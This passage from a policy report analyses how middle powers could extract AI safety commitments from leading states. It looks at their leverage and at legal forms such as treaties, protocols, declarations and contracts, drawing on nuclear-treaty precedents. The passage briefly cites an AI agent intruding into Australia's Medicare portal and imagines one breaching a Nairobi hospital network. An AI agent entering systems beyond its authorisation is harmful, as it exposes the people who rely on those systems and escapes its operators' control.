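In an October 2026 commentary for Project Syndicate, Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed extending this method to a group of countries. They argued that the industry's voluntary commitments are not enough and that middle powers should make access to their combined markets conditional on mandatory pre-release testing and independent audits. They named India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They also want these countries to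 share testing facilities, set up common incident-reporting systems, and agree on red lines before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

The proposal makes economic sense because most of the cost of a safety test is fixed. A company that has tested a model for Brussels can show the same results to Tokyo and Brasília for very little more. Each new member therefore raises the price of refusing the conditions much more than the price of meeting them. (Whether trade law permits such conditions is a separate problem.)

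Each member also has a reason to leave. If a laboratory withholds a model rather than accept an audit, the first government to waive the condition gets the model for its companies and perhaps a data centre in return. Several of the proposed members may not want to join at all. ECFR's *Capability club* concluded in February that most middle powers were uninterested in joint regulation and preferred to promote innovation, citing Japan and India. The summer's attacks may have changed some minds, and Japan has since signed the Paris Declaration. But the declaration requires much less of Japan than closing its market to a popular American product would.

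A milder option is to threaten to buy elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that a bloc of middle powers could answer American restrictions by turning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies offer near-frontier ones very cheaply. The threat could help a government get better prices or reliable access, but it is a poor way to get safety promises. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and its maker usually cannot see what users do with it.

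### Chipmaking equipment and memory

A few American allies make products that are currently essential to frontier AI. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung produce most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. Japan supplies wafers and specialised materials, Germany supplies optics, and Taiwan manufactures most of the processors. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that five American companies will spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. That spending depends on continued supply from these allies.

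A government could use this position by refusing export licences until Washington agreed to a safety commitment. How quickly the refusal worked would depend on the product. Every new AI processor needs new memory chips, so a Korean embargo would slow the construction of data centres within months. Lithography machines last for many years, so a Dutch embargo would do little at first unless ASML also stopped servicing the machines it had already sold. Under either embargo, companies could go on training models with the chips in their existing data centres.

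The embargo would hurt the country that imposed it at least as much as its target. South Korea's memory makers would lose their best customers, and the United States would have good reason to help Micron, an American company that makes the same kind of memory in Asia, replace them. American law also covers some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Washington could cut ASML off from American parts, though it cannot use these rules to force the company to deliver a machine. Supplier countries also depend on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

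For these reasons Brookings advises against using such supplies to apply pressure. It recommends making the mutual dependence more visible, so that each side has a reason for restraint. This is sensible advice for a country that wants to keep its access to AI, but it is less useful to one that wants a new commitment, because a supplier that has ruled out withholding anything has to offer something else.

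### Sites and power

Frontier AI needs land, electricity and permits, and American companies are looking for all three abroad. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that middle powers host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. It also predicts that companies would welcome the arrangement, since computing capacity abroad would strengthen their bargaining position with their own government.

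A host could ask for safety terms in the same contract, such as a log of every agent run in the building, notice of incidents within three days, and entry for its inspectors. Australia's hope that onshore training will bring "access and influence" rests on similar reasoning. But the host must supply electricity, water and often subsidies, and it competes with other hosts. A company that finds Australia's terms too strict can approach the Gulf states instead, whose sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment*.

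The host's position improves after construction, because the company cannot move the building. But the company knows this beforehand and may keep its most sensitive work at home. A deeper limit, according to the Atlantic Council, is that whoever has legal authority over the company has authority over the model, wherever it runs. A contract that guarantees access offers little protection if the US government can order the company to break it. According to Chatham House, countries that align themselves with an AI superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has done through its investments, get advanced technology quickly but have few options if the superpower's priorities change.

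### Researchers and testers

Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI site. But *Digital swing states* attributes nearly 70% of top-tier researchers to those two countries. Both figures may be right, because the first includes people who come from other countries but work in the United States or China, such as a Canadian in San Francisco. Researchers who have emigrated give their home countries limited leverage in negotiations. A democracy cannot forbid its scientists to emigrate, so it can only make staying more attractive, with salaries and computing power.

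Testing specialists are more useful in a bargain. The British AI Security Institute, the US government and private groups helped Anthropic test the safeguards of Fable 5, one of its most capable models, before launch. They and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours on the work, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company found weaknesses while it could still fix them, and the British government learned what the model could do before its public release.

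Britain would gain little by withholding this help. Anthropic would lose a good tester but could still release the model, and Britain would lose its early access. Testing expertise is more useful in a trade where a country contributes evaluators and receives a legal right to the access that AI labs now give it voluntarily. Few governments could offer this, because a competent institute takes years to build and has to compete with the labs for staff.

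### Votes and signatures

Every government can vote at the United Nations and can sign or refuse to sign international agreements. The United States and China, the two leading states, both currently want signatures. Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, has 24 signatories. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, and Kazakhstan has joined both initiatives.

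Washington apparently dislikes this. According to Brookings, Reuters obtained a draft letter in which the State Department tells governments that Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It isn't known whether or when the department would send it. The warning makes sense only if American officials think signatures matter, so a government can ask for something in return for its own. Kazakhstan, for example, could request incident warnings from both Beijing and Washington. But the letter's wording could also cover a group that middle powers set up by themselves, and a state that joined one might have to give up its place in Pax Silica.

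General Assembly votes have less force against a state that does not care about losing them, and the Trump administration has shown that it will accept embarrassment over AI. China probably has more to lose from an adverse vote, because it presents itself as the champion of developing countries in these debates.

### What leading states can withhold

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too.

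Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It complied but argued that the government should block a model only through a transparent process set out in law. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), adds that less than two weeks earlier Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. The administration also kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 publicly, but later lifted the restrictions on both companies.

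The order showed that partners of the United States can lose the best models overnight, without a reason they can contest. That matters to any government considering a threat, even though the order was not, as far as is known, retaliation against anyone's AI law. The order was clumsy because Americans lost access too, but the next one could be more precise. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. Once companies have such controls, Washington will be able to cut off foreigners, or perhaps a single country, with much less disruption at home.

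Tariffs are the more familiar threat. In August 2025 Trump threatened additional tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. Soares reports that after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Brookings expects even a cautious coalition of middle powers to face a reaction, which might include licence conditions on advanced processors, stricter terms in cloud contracts, and pressure through security relationships. Japan and Poland depend on American troops, so pressure through security relationships would worry them more than a tariff.

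China has similar authority over its own laboratories, which must register models with the state before public release. A government that switched to Chinese models would be exposed to decisions in Beijing instead of Washington.

### Leicht's case against steering from abroad

Some analysts think smaller states should give up trying to influence frontier AI development. Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, makes the fullest case for this in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay addressed to AI safety advocates who hope to use middle powers to pressure American laboratories.

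Leicht's argument begins with the EU, whose rules on market entry also work as rules on development because its market is large enough that companies will not build a separate model for Europe. He accepts that the AI Act's safety provisions are better than the rest of it. But he thinks that as soon as one of them becomes a real burden, the affected company will enlist the US administration and Brussels will give way. That would leave the transparency provisions, and he doubts that they add much to what SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, already provides.

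He thinks international agreements do no better, because the UN cannot impose anything a major power opposes. The only plan he considers large enough for the task comes from Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations. As he describes it, middle powers would threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. He thinks it would be impossible to win support for this, since there is no way to back out and any country that defected would be richly rewarded.

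Leicht also expects matters to get worse. Few American politicians were paying attention when the EU passed its earlier privacy law, and companies had adapted by the time the politicians noticed. AI is too prominent for that to happen again, and Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would invite Europeans to regulate American companies. Each attempt also takes influence that a middle power could have used for its own defences and economy.

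Events since August have only partly tested this. Leicht wrote before the AI Office had used its powers, and he thought serious enforcement unlikely. The Commission has gone further than that suggests. It sent its first requests within weeks of Trump's threat over the Google fine, followed up with harder questions, and may soon open formal proceedings. However, answering questions is a small burden for a company. Leicht predicted that Brussels would retreat when a rule began to hurt companies, and no rule has done so yet. A large fine, or an order to change how OpenAI trains its agents, would be a better test.

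His argument is also much stronger against some requests than others. He is probably right that Washington would resist a foreign limit on training, since American companies could lose their lead. Notice of incidents is a much smaller request, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the Trump administration have all shown some willingness to give it. A government that asks for warnings isn't sacrificing its national interest either, as when Australia wanted to know about the security hole in its own Medicare server.

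Leicht concedes that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but he calls using it economically suicidal and thinks only a desperate government would try. In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, he adds that trade ties may not protect these countries as AI becomes more of a military technology, so they need strategic leverage too. He has since argued, in *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That would give them something to bargain with, but it would also add another competitor to the race that many safety advocates want to slow.

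When smaller states should bargain depends partly on whether their leverage grows or shrinks with time. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only increase. If so, middle powers should ask for binding promises now, because they will have less to offer later. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also predicts a growing gap between great and middle powers, but argues that the leading states will still depend on other countries' resources. In that case, middle powers will still be able to bargain in ten years.

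American politics may move faster than either. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. The EU has since renewed its push for a global pact, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk. But Trump remains president, and even a friendlier Congress cannot ratify a treaty he refuses to submit.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

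Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider four possible futures, which differ in how fast frontier AI progresses and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives. They call these futures Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, AI progress is fast and a few American companies have a large lead. Nobody can copy their models, partly because the companies have learned to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The US government then has the motive and the means to restrict access, and the June order would be an early example. Some middle powers may do best to secure a place in the supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. The paper describes such positions as valuable in almost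 every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Its example is Taiwan, which invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s and would be worse off today if it hadn't.

The paper is mainly about access and economic standing, but its second variable, the gap between the leading companies and other developers, also affects safety bargains. When the gap is large, a commitment from three or four companies covers most of the danger, but their home government can punish anyone who presses for it. When the gap is small, a smaller state can survive losing American models, so it can bargain more boldly and may find commitments easier to get. But those commitments cover less of the danger, because dozens of other developers, some with open-weight models, can produce systems nearly as dangerous.

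### The Netherlands and Sierra Leone

The Netherlands and Sierra Leone both signed the Paris Declaration, and they have very different means of getting anything stronger.

| Source of leverage | Netherlands | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Through the EU and its AI Act | Too small alone; could adopt a larger group's conditions |
| Chip equipment and memory | ASML's lithography machines | None |
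| Sites and power | Some, but the electricity grid is congested | Very little; many homes lack electricity |
| Researchers | Strong universities | Few |
| Testing expertise | Enough to contribute to joint testing | Perhaps tests in local languages such as Krio |
| Votes | One at the UN, and a say in EU decisions | One at the UN, within a group of 54 African states |

Suppose both ask the US government for a binding promise to notify them of incidents within three days. The Dutch government could threaten to stop ASML's exports, but the threat would be out of proportion to the request, and American officials would not believe it. Carrying it out would also damage the country's most valuable company and a security alliance that the Dutch need.

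The Netherlands could also use this position without threatening anybody. It has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines to China, largely at American urging, and Washington has repeatedly asked for tighter controls on older ones. Each time, the Dutch could ask for something modest in return, such as notice of incidents. For anything that affects training, they would do better to work through the EU, where any retaliation would be spread across 27 countries.

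Sierra Leone has no comparable favour to trade. If it banned ChatGPT, OpenAI would hardly be affected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* distinguishes middle powers, which have working economies and bureaucracies to build on, from the least developed countries, which largely lack them. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, small states promised not to build nuclear weapons. A similar promise not to build a frontier model would give Sierra Leone no leverage, because nobody expects it to build one.

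Sierra Leone does have some options that require few resources. If LaForge and Orr's coalition were formed, Sierra Leone could admit only models that had passed the coalition's audit. It would not need to test models itself, and companies that had already met the condition elsewhere would have no reason to object. It could also make its support for the next version of Macron's declaration depend on a clause that entitles every signatory to the same warnings. Sierra Leone is the only sub-Saharan African country behind the declaration, and its support helps France present the text as more than a project of rich countries. The French government could grant the clause for incidents at Mistral AI, but for incidents at OpenAI it would still need the company or the US government to agree.

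## By what legal routes could a leading state be bound to smaller ones?

A government that has something to offer must still decide what legal form the promise it wants in return should take. It has five options:

1. a treaty under which both sides take on duties;
2. a protocol, here meaning a short supplementary agreement that smaller states attach to their own treaty and invite the leading states to sign;
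3. a public declaration in which a leading state commits itself;
4. a clause in a treaty between other states, such as the United States and China, that grants rights to outsiders;
5. a contract with an AI company.

All of these except the contract create obligations between states, which a smaller state would have trouble enforcing in court. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have consented. Some states, including Britain, Australia and Kenya, have consented in advance to most claims by others that have done the same. The United States withdrew its general consent in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it, and the People's Republic of China has never given any. Either could still accept the court's jurisdiction in a particular treaty, so a smaller state has to negotiate for access to a court as well as for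 the promise itself.

### A treaty with duties on both sides

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, is the best-known bargain between a few powerful states and nearly all others. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. The bargain is mainly in four articles.

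- Article II: states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.
- Article III: those states accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
- Article IV: all parties keep the right to civil nuclear energy and must help each other to exchange equipment and knowledge.
- Article VI: all parties must negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

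The weaker side's duties are much more precise than the stronger side's. Inspectors can check whether Japan has diverted plutonium from a power station. Article VI sets no timetable beyond "an early date", has no numerical targets and provides for no inspections, so a nuclear power can nearly always claim to be complying. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals lapsed in February 2026 (Lee and Wang, *Xi and Putin warn against Trump's Golden Dome missile plans*, 2026). The 1996 test ban treaty still cannot enter into force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

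Smaller states also gave up a means of pressure in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended and its parties extended it indefinitely rather than for fixed periods. Fixed extensions would have let smaller states ask every few years what the nuclear powers had done about Article VI before agreeing to continue. An AI treaty could expire after five years unless the smaller parties renewed it.

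The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce Article VI by filing cases at the ICJ against all nine nuclear-armed states in April 2014. It asked the court to declare them in breach and order them to comply within a year, according to ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017). Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The other six, including the United States and China, would have had to agree to be sued, and none did, according to the law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*.

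The court dismissed the three remaining cases without deciding whether anyone had broken the treaty. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), the court found that no legal dispute existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because Britain could not have known that it was being accused. At a conference in Mexico two months earlier, the Marshallese delegation had said that nuclear-armed states were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". But Britain was not at the conference, and the speech did not mention anything Britain had done. Vice-President Yusuf objected that his colleagues had invented a new condition, since the court accepted that a state need not give notice before suing. Alvarez-Jimenez, in *The International Law Gaze*,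 called the outcome a fiasco and accused the court of bowing to nuclear weapons states.

A formal letter to London before filing would probably have fixed the defect. But in 2017 Britain changed the terms of its general consent to the court's jurisdiction. Britain now requires six months' notice of a claim, and it excludes cases about nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognised nuclear powers take part. A smaller state should therefore have the court's jurisdiction written into the AI treaty itself, which the other side cannot change alone.

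Smaller states can get an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice without a leading state's consent, because the UN General Assembly can request one by majority vote. In 1996 the court advised that states must both conduct and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament, and in 2025, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, it gave an opinion on climate change. Such opinions carry weight in later negotiations but are not binding.

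Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, recommend a framework convention for AI, a broad treaty whose parties add the details later in protocols. They acknowledge that many such conventions have been ineffective, so they advise including specific obligations from the start on issues where states already agree. The history of Article VI supports this advice. Incident notice is a good candidate for such an obligation because it is the request that has met the least resistance.

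An AI treaty would also have to cover private companies, whose acts international law does not normally attribute to their governments. The United States would not be responsible for an intrusion merely because OpenAI is American. The treaty would have to require the American government to make its companies give notice, so that the government would itself be in breach if it failed to make them do so. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a designated treaty. It argues that a state should answer for the agents it deploys, but does not cover those of private actors.

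Ratifying a treaty in the United States usually requires the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can also conclude an executive agreement without that vote. It binds the country under international law, but a later president can usually end it more easily than a treaty. Even a ratified treaty may allow withdrawal. The NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the leading states would probably demand a similar exit from any treaty on AI.

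### A protocol that smaller states write

In 1967, Latin American governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from their region. They wrote a separate agreement for the nuclear powers, which had not been parties to the negotiations. The five-article *Additional Protocol II to the Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (1967) requires any power that ratifies it to respect the region's nuclear-weapon-free status, not to contribute to violations, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members.

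The protocol took effect for each power on the day it deposited its ratification, so none had to wait for its rivals. Britain ratified in 1969, the United States in 1971, France and China in 1974 and the Soviet Union in 1979, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol II to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. It took almost 12 years to bind all five, although they gave up little by making the promise. None had much reason to use nuclear weapons in Latin America, and the region was offering to stay out of the arms race, which they wanted.

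The powers still qualified their promise. The treaty forbids reservations, and the protocol extends that rule to the powers, so the United States ratified with "understandings and declarations", as a United Nations record shows. In one, it said it would regard an armed attack by a member, assisted by a nuclear-armed state, as incompatible with that member's own duties. That gave the United States grounds to claim that its promise no longer applied.

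Later zones have copied the method with mixed results. The United Nations' *Protocols to the Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone Treaties* shows this as of the end of 2020, and a later survey, *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, April 2026), shows the same.

| Zone | Powers that have ratified the non-use protocol | Powers that have not |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | All five | None |
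| South Pacific | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States (signed 1996) |
| Southeast Asia | None | All five (none has signed) |
| Africa | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States (signed 1996) |
| Central Asia | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States (signed 2014) |

President Obama sent the South Pacific and African protocols to the Senate in 2011 and the Central Asian one in 2015, but the Senate has approved none of them. A smaller state that obtains an American signature on an AI protocol may therefore wait decades for the protocol to bind the United States.

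The Southeast Asian protocol would restrict the nuclear powers most. It covers members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, including disputed waters in the South China Sea, and would bar submarines inside the zone from firing nuclear weapons at targets outside it. The powers object that this interferes with navigation and military planning. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, attributes the deadlock to reservations that Russia, France and Britain want to attach. Malaysia's foreign minister announced in July 2025 that China would sign as soon as the documents were ready, according to The Jakarta Post's *Malaysia says China ready to sign SEA nuclear weapons free treaty* (2025). Nine months later, Samuel and colleagues still listed no assurances.

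In Central Asia, by contrast, four powers ratified within about 15 months of signing. Samuel and colleagues think that clearer territorial limits, fewer disputes over transit and strong inspections made ratification easier. Mongolia declared itself a single-state nuclear-weapon-free zone, but the powers refused to give an individual state a binding assurance because they feared the precedent. They issued political declarations instead in 2012.

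For AI, these cases suggest a short protocol, requested by a group and limited to one subject. Kenya, Singapore and Norway could sign a treaty on sharing incident reports among themselves and attach a two-page protocol for the United States and China that doesn't mention training limits. The smaller states would have difficulty finding something to give in return, since a promise not to build frontier AI would do little to persuade either power. They might instead offer to preserve evidence after an intrusion and send it to the company whose AI agent was involved, to help it find out what the agent did.

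### A public declaration

A state can also bind itself by announcing that it will do something. The International Court of Justice held this in the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974). Australia and New Zealand had sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to appear in court, but in 1974 its president and ministers publicly announced that France would stop testing in the atmosphere after that year's series. The court held that these statements were legally binding. Because Australia had therefore obtained what it wanted, the court dismissed the case.

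The French statements were binding because France had made them publicly and with the intention of being bound. No other state had to accept them or give anything in return. Relying on France's own words also spared the court from ruling on whether the tests were legal. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the case, observes that France might well have ignored an unfavourable ruling.

In 1995 France announced a new series of tests, this time underground. New Zealand asked the court to reopen its case, but the judges refused because the 1974 judgment dealt only with atmospheric tests.

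The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers who codify international law, set out ten principles for such statements in its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006). Four of the document's points matter most for a smaller state.

- Speaker: heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their countries. Other officials can do so within their field if they have the authority.
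- Wording: only clear and specific statements create obligations, and courts should read doubtful ones narrowly.
- Context: a court should consider the circumstances and how other states reacted.
- Withdrawal: a state may not revoke its promise arbitrarily. Whether it has done so depends on the promise's own terms, on how far others have relied on it, and on whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

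President Trump could therefore bind the United States to an incident-notice rule without asking the Senate, but he would have to do so clearly. His description of the White House accord as "morally binding" would count against any claim that he intended a legal obligation. Jason Kwon's promise that OpenAI will notify affected parties immediately falls outside these principles because he does not speak for a state. If a leading state made such a declaration, Kenya should welcome the promise in writing and identify the emergency plans that now depend on it. That reply would be useful evidence if a later president tried to withdraw the promise.

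The nuclear powers' security assurances leave the states that receive them exposed, because the powers can rewrite them. In April 1995, a month before the vote on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each of the five powers declared that it would not use nuclear weapons against treaty members that had none. All but China made an exception for a state that attacked them in alliance with a nuclear power. The Security Council took note of the declarations, but the powers have generally treated them as political rather than legally binding. In 2010 the United States limited its assurance to states that comply with their non-proliferation obligations, and it decides for itself which states do. Non-nuclear states have been asking for a treaty instead for decades.

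Ukraine's case is worse. In 1994 it agreed to join the NPT and send the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia. In the Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Lawyers still disagree about whether the memorandum is a treaty. In 2013 the American embassy in Minsk said the matching memorandum for Belarus was not legally binding.

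Clearer wording in the Budapest Memorandum might not have protected Ukraine, since Russia's invasion also broke the UN Charter, which certainly binds it. The memorandum provided only for consultations and, after a nuclear attack or threat, an appeal to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The timing also put Ukraine at a disadvantage, because it had given up all its warheads by 1996, while the promises it received had to hold indefinitely. A state that trades a data-centre site for incident warnings would therefore do better to renew the operating permit every year than to grant a permanent one.

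### Voluntary inspections

One set of nuclear declarations did lead to binding agreements. During the NPT negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspectors would visit their civil reactors but not those of their American or British competitors. They worried about cost and industrial espionage. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised to open American nuclear plants to the same inspectors, except those with direct significance for national security, and Britain made a similar offer.

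All five powers later signed agreements with the IAEA. The American one, which the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* lists as a "voluntary offer agreement", entered into force in 1980. The US government lists eligible sites and may remove any of them, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The agency has inspected only a few, partly because its budget is limited and a country that may legally have nuclear weapons is a low priority. The inspections achieve very little as a check on weapons. They were meant to answer the complaint about unequal treatment, and they helped make the treaty acceptable to Germany and Japan.

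Smaller states could make the same complaint about AI. If Japan admits outside evaluators to its laboratories, it can ask American laboratories to admit them on the same terms. Washington might find this easier to accept than a general duty to submit to inspection. But an exception for national security would probably cover the most capable models, which Japan would most want its evaluators to see.

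### A right granted to outsiders

If the United States and China turned their incident channel into a treaty, they could give Kenya a right to warnings even though Kenya would not be a party. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers this in four articles.

- Article 34: a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent.
- Article 35: an outsider takes on a duty only if it expressly accepts the duty in writing.
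- Article 36: an outsider gains a right if the parties intend to give one to that state, to a group it belongs to, or to all states. Its consent is presumed unless it objects or the treaty provides otherwise.
- Article 37: the parties may not revoke or change the right if they intended it to be irrevocable without the outsider's consent.

China is a party to the convention. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

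The Panama Canal offers a precedent. In a 1901 treaty with Britain, the United States agreed that the future canal would be open to ships of all nations on equal terms. In 1912 Congress exempted American coastal shipping from the tolls. Britain protested that this broke the treaty, and Congress repealed the exemption in 1914. Norwegian shipowners benefited, although Norway was not a party. It is less certain whether Norway could have demanded equal treatment on its own. In 1932 the ICJ's predecessor held that a court should not lightly presume that a treaty's parties meant to give an outsider a right rather than just a benefit.

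Kenya would therefore need explicit wording, for example that "any state whose systems are affected has a right to notice" and that the parties cannot remove this right without that state's consent. Kenya would not take part in the negotiations, so it would have to persuade Washington or Beijing to propose the clause. By contrast, Kenya could rely on a most-favoured-nation clause only if it already had its own agreement with a leading state.

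Enforcement would probably depend on the other party. Britain defended equal tolls because its own ships used the canal, but China would gain little directly from a warning sent to Kenya about an American agent. China might still complain on Kenya's behalf, but Kenya could hardly rely on it to be as strict about incidents at Chinese laboratories.

### A contract with the company

A smaller state can avoid these problems by contracting with the company. The state might include a safety clause when it buys an AI system for its civil service or licenses a data centre. The US Department of Defense already does something similar with its standard contract clause on cybersecurity, which requires suppliers to report incidents affecting their systems within 72 hours of discovery.

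Contracts are also easier to enforce. In April 2021 the European Commission sued the drugmaker AstraZeneca in Brussels over late deliveries of Covid vaccines. In June, about two months later, a judge issued an enforceable order requiring the company to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing dose, though the Commission had asked for more. In the Marshall Islands' case, the ICJ took almost two and a half years to decide that it would not hear the case.

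A state that does not trust the company's home courts can choose arbitration, in which private judges decide the dispute. More than 170 states, including the United States, China and Kenya, belong to the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards with few exceptions. For example, Kenya could win an award in London and collect it from the company's bank accounts in California.

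An ordinary software contract covers only the service the customer has bought. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal, so a standard clause would not have applied even if Services Australia had been a ChatGPT customer. The promise should therefore cover every agent that the company or its affiliates run, anywhere, including in training. The parent company should also sign, because a local subsidiary may have few assets.

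The main weakness of a contract is that it binds only the company that signs it. A government that buys 2,000 subscriptions has little bargaining power, and a company with no business in the country has no reason to sign. The company's home government can also intervene, as the US government did with Anthropic in June. Contracts usually excuse a supplier whose own government forbids it to perform, and the US government could also forbid a company to disclose an incident.

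### A 72-hour duty to notify

Suppose an agent run by an American company enters the network of a hospital in Nairobi. The company has promised to notify Kenya within 72 hours of discovering such an incident, but it takes 29 days, as long as OpenAI took to tell Australia after recording the Medicare breach. During the 26 extra days, a criminal gang finds the same hole and encrypts the hospital's records. Kenya's options would depend on the form of the promise.

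| Form of the promise | Whom Kenya could sue | Where | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty with duties on both sides | The United States | The ICJ or arbitration, if the treaty provides for it | A finding of breach, and compensation for losses that timely notice would have prevented |
| Protocol | The United States, once it has ratified | The ICJ or arbitration, if the protocol itself provides for it | The same |
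| Declaration | The United States | Nowhere, unless the United States consents | A finding that the president's words were binding, and compensation |
| Right under a US-China treaty | The United States | Nowhere, unless the treaty opens its dispute procedure to outsiders | Breach of Kenya's right to notice, and compensation |
| Contract | The company | Arbitration, or the court named in the contract | A fixed sum for each day of delay, or an end to the contract |

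Under a treaty, whether Kenya has a claim depends on what the United States promised. American negotiators would probably offer to pass on any warning their government received. If the company never told the government, the United States would have kept that promise and Kenya would have no claim. Kenya needs a stronger promise, that the United States will ensure its companies give notice within 72 hours of discovering an incident. Late notice would then be an American breach even if no official had known about the incident.

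Mexico has sued the United States over a similar duty. Under a 1963 convention, police must tell arrested foreigners without delay that they may contact their consulate. In 2004 the ICJ found that American authorities had failed to do so for 51 Mexicans sentenced to death, and ordered a review of their cases. Mexico could sue because both countries had signed an optional protocol that accepted the court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew from that protocol in 2005. In 2008 its Supreme Court ruled that the judgment did not bind Texas courts, and Texas executed one of the men. Kenya should therefore ask for a clause accepting a court's jurisdiction in the treaty's main text, and for an American law that imposes the duty on companies directly.

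A smaller state may not get a clause that lets it take disputes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ). After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the United States and China joined a convention that requires states to give notice of nuclear accidents with effects across borders, but both opted out of its provisions on arbitration and the ICJ. A protocol can also lack a disputes clause. Protocol II to the Treaty of Tlatelolco carries over the main treaty's rules on ratification, reservations and withdrawal, but not its article on settling disputes.

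If the promise was only a presidential declaration, Kenya's best option would be to cite it publicly and ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion. The opinion could confirm that the United States was bound, but it could not award Kenya any money. If the promise was part of a US-China treaty, Kenya could also ask China to raise the matter.

The contract would give Kenya the simplest claim. If the agreed sum were $50,000 a day, the company would owe $1.3 million for 26 days, and Kenya would not have to prove that earlier notice would have stopped the gang. The sum could not be out of proportion to Kenya's interest in prompt notice, because courts in many countries refuse to enforce such penalties. If the company also operated a data centre under a Kenyan licence, the government could suspend the licence without suing. But if the agent belonged to a Chinese laboratory with no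 Kenyan customers, there would be no contract to enforce, and Kenya would need a promise from the Chinese government.

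## Would a most-favoured-nation clause carry safety commitments to smaller states?
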